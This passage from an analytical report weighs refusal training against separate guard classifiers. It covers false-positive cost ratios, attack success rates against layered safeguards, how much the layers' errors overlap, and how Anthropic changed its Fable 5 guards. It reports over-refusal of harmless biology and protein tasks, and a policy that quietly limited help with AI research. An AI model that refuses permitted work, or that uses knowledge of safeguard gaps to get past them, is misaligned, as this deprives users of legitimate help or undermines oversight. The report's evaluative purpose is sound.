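Refusals in the first column of figures are false positives. It is less clear whether those in the next two columns are, because the prompts describe legitimate research on dangerous targets. The choice between Grok 4.20 and Claude Opus 4.6 depends on how those refusals are classified. If a model should refuse all the tasks on toxins and controlled pathogens, and such tasks make up 1% of requests, Opus is preferable at cost ratios above about 164. Both models refused all the plainly harmful prompts in the test, so if a model should refuse only those, Grok has the lower cost at any ratio.

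Weidener and colleagues rank the models by subtracting the refusal rate on human proteins from the rate on toxins and controlled pathogens. Grok ranks first. The subtraction gives a percentage point of either error the same weight, which implies a cost ratio. If 1% of real requests are harmful, the ratio is 99, meaning that answering a harmful request is treated as 99 times as bad as refusing a harmless one.

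The Claude refusals seem to come largely from a filter. Anthropic's service returned every Claude refusal of a plainly harmful prompt as filtered content, and did the same for most of the Claude refusals in a follow-up test with other system prompts. Weidener and colleagues therefore treat the Claude figures as describing Anthropic's whole service rather than the model's weights. They also point out that 99.8% of the Claude refusals in the main test had the reason code "safety policy", but this is weak additional evidence because their procedure automatically assigned that code to filtered responses.

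Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.3% of harmless tasks on human proteins, and Opus 4.7 refused 76.6%. Weidener and colleagues call this a step backwards, since detection of the dangerous tasks did not improve. But Opus 4.6 already refused all the tasks on toxins and controlled pathogens, so the audit could not have measured an improvement there. It also included no disguised attacks, which a stricter filter might catch. False positives did increase, but the audit's results don't establish whether Anthropic changed the model or the filter, or what benefit the change had.

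Refusal rates also varied greatly by type of task. For human proteins, the four Claude models refused 10% of requests to predict a protein's structure and 84% of requests to design an enzyme.

### One model with and without a guard

Sharma and colleagues measured each layer's contribution on a sample of the testers' attack prompts. About 16% succeeded against a version of Claude with no safety training, and 14% against the version with trained refusals. Adding the request classifier reduced the success rate to 2%, and adding the answer classifier lowered it to 0.5%. Together, the two classifiers stopped about 96% of the attacks that had got past the trained refusals.

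That comparison favours the guard because the guard specialized in the subjects of the attacks, while the refusal training covered every kind of harm. The guard tested was also the prototype that refused 44% of ordinary traffic, and a model tuned to refuse that often would probably have stopped more attacks too.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. According to Heloir Yan's *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, it has the same weights as Mythos 5 but different guards. Running the same requests through both models would isolate the effect of the guards. However, *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, notes that independent testers could not evaluate Mythos 5 because Anthropic restricted access to it.

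At launch, the guard sent flagged requests on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. In the announcement quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Anthropic said that more than 95% of sessions had no such switch. The evaluation company Artificial Analysis saw a switch on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions. Another evaluator, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions.

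These rates do not conflict, because they cover different mixes of requests and are in different units. If a typical session contained 20 requests, each with the same independent chance of a switch, a rate of 5% per session would mean about 0.26% per request.

A small unsigned test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, ran 120 MMLU questions on Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. Fable 5's safety classifier blocked 43 of them, including all 15 on high-school biology and 11 of 15 on virology, but none of the 60 on mathematics, philosophy, econometrics and computer security. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The results are only a rough indication because the test had just 15 questions per subject and used a different model as the control. They are consistent with Anthropic's account that the company deliberately blocked almost all biology at launch.

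The model's own refusals appear to have been much rarer. In the system card published with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic describes very low rates of refusal on harmless prompts related to its usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias. The guard covers different subjects, so the two rates are not directly comparable, but together they suggest that Anthropic put most of its caution about biology into the guard.

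### When two layers make the same mistakes

The combined error rates of a tuned model and a guard depend on how far their errors overlap. Suppose the model refuses 2% of harmless requests and misses 10% of harmful ones, while the guard blocks 1% of harmless requests and misses 20% of harmful ones. A request gets an answer only if both layers let it through.

| Overlap between the layers' errors | Harmless requests lost | Harmful requests answered |
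|---|---|---|
| As large as possible | 2% | 10% |
| None beyond chance | 2.98% | 2% |
| As small as possible | 3% | 0% |

Overlap reduces the number of harmless requests rejected but increases the number of harmful ones answered. The amount of overlap can differ between harmless and harmful requests, so the best combination rejects 2% of harmless requests and answers no harmful ones, while the worst rejects 3% of harmless requests and answers 10% of harmful ones.

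Suppose 1,000 out of a million requests are harmful. If the guard's and the model's errors overlap only by chance, adding the guard blocks about 9,790 more harmless requests and prevents 80 harmful answers, which is worthwhile at a cost ratio above about 122. If the guard misses every harmful request that the model misses, it prevents no harmful answers and isn't worthwhile at any ratio.

Real layers probably make some of the same mistakes, because the same disguised request may be hard for both. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on attacks, a probe's scores were less correlated with those of a separate language-model classifier than two such classifiers' scores were with each other. Pairing the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than pairing two classifiers, at the same refusal rate on WildChat. An operator choosing a second layer should therefore consider its errors on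 cases the first layer gets wrong, as well as its overall accuracy.

Each layer can block different harmless requests, so the errors can add up. Of 1,000 real conversations about chemistry, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 3.6%, and Sharma and colleagues' guard blocked another 3.4% that the model had answered. The guard therefore nearly doubled the number of conversations refused or blocked, although it may have been right to block some of them.

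Blocking a request whenever either layer flags it also discards information. If both layers produce scores, the system can add them, as the two-stage guard does. Moderate scores from both layers can then be enough to block a request, while a stray high score from one may not be. A tuned model without a refusal marker produces no score to add.

### The comparison that deployments do not make

None of these deployments isolates the effect of training the error costs into a model. Anthropic's models differ from one another in size, data and refusal training, and the guards changed along with them. The guards were also trained, in some cases with unequal error weights. A low refusal rate may come from a better classifier, a higher threshold, a narrower policy or easier traffic.

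In a direct test, a developer would train two versions of one base model, one with stronger refusal training and one with weaker refusal training plus a guard. The developer would adjust both until they refused or blocked the same share of harmless requests from the same traffic, then compare the harmful requests each answered. Yuan and colleagues trained a controlled pair of models that differed in refusal method, but neither had a guard. Sharma and colleagues added a guard but did not adjust the refusal training to match.

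Missed harm is hard to measure. Attack tests measure how a system handles the attacks in the test, but it is unknown how much of real traffic consists of such attacks or how much damage each successful one does. The total cost of a deployed system's errors is therefore uncertain even when its refusal rate is known to a hundredth of a percentage point.

### Changing the costs, the users or the rules

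Deployments give clearer evidence about how easily an operator can change each kind of system.

| What changes | Refusal tuning | Guard model |
|---|---|---|
| The cost of an error | Change the examples or rewards and retrain | Move the threshold |
| The group of users | Train another version or add instructions to the prompt | Use a different threshold or guard for that group |
| The definition of harm | Write new examples and retrain the chatbot | Rewrite the rules and retrain the guard |
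| The chatbot | Repeat the refusal training | Recalibrate the guard, and retrain any probe that uses the chatbot's activations |

Fable 5 went through several such changes in its first months. Its launch policy allowed Anthropic to limit the model's help with developing advanced language models without telling the user. Willison (2026) reports in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* that by 11 June, after an outcry, Anthropic had promised to make these interventions visible. The change affected what happens after detection and did not require a new definition of harm.

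The rewritten biology rules and retrained classifier described at the start of this report were introduced in August. In Anthropic's tests, the update cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. On 1 September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users could also expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. These figures cover only one of the two errors, because they don't show how many harmful requests the new guards miss.

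Commercial pressure was part of the reason. The founder of a company that routes requests between models told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. The cost of a false positive to a developer therefore includes the possible loss of customers, and can rise quickly when a competitor offers a less restrictive model.

A wrong answer from a more capable model can do more damage, which justifies a lower threshold for blocking. According to the Fable 5.1 system card, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin because the model was better at cyber tasks, and accepted that the classifiers would block some harmless uses. These classifiers produced fewer false positives than those on Fable 5 at launch but were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. Claude Sonnet 5 is much less capable at cyber tasks than Mythos 5, and Anthropic gave it safeguards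 similar to those on Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

Refusal tuning is harder to adjust in this way. Sharma and colleagues tried to remove harmful behaviour by fine-tuning a model on successful attacks, but the correction did not carry over reliably, for instance from ordinary text to code. Each new round of tuning can also change refusals on unrelated subjects, as in the experiment on political propaganda, so the developer has to retest the whole model. A separate guard does not change the chatbot's answers to the requests it lets through.

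A company can replace a guard on its servers without releasing a new model, so a measured false-positive rate may be out of date within weeks, which is a problem for anyone who studies or depends on these systems. For example, the June biology figures for Fable 5 no longer applied after August.

A guard also works only where the operator controls access to the model. Once a developer publishes the weights for download, a separate guard protects only people who choose to run it. Trained refusals stay in the published weights, but further training can remove them, so neither method gives the developer lasting control over the errors.
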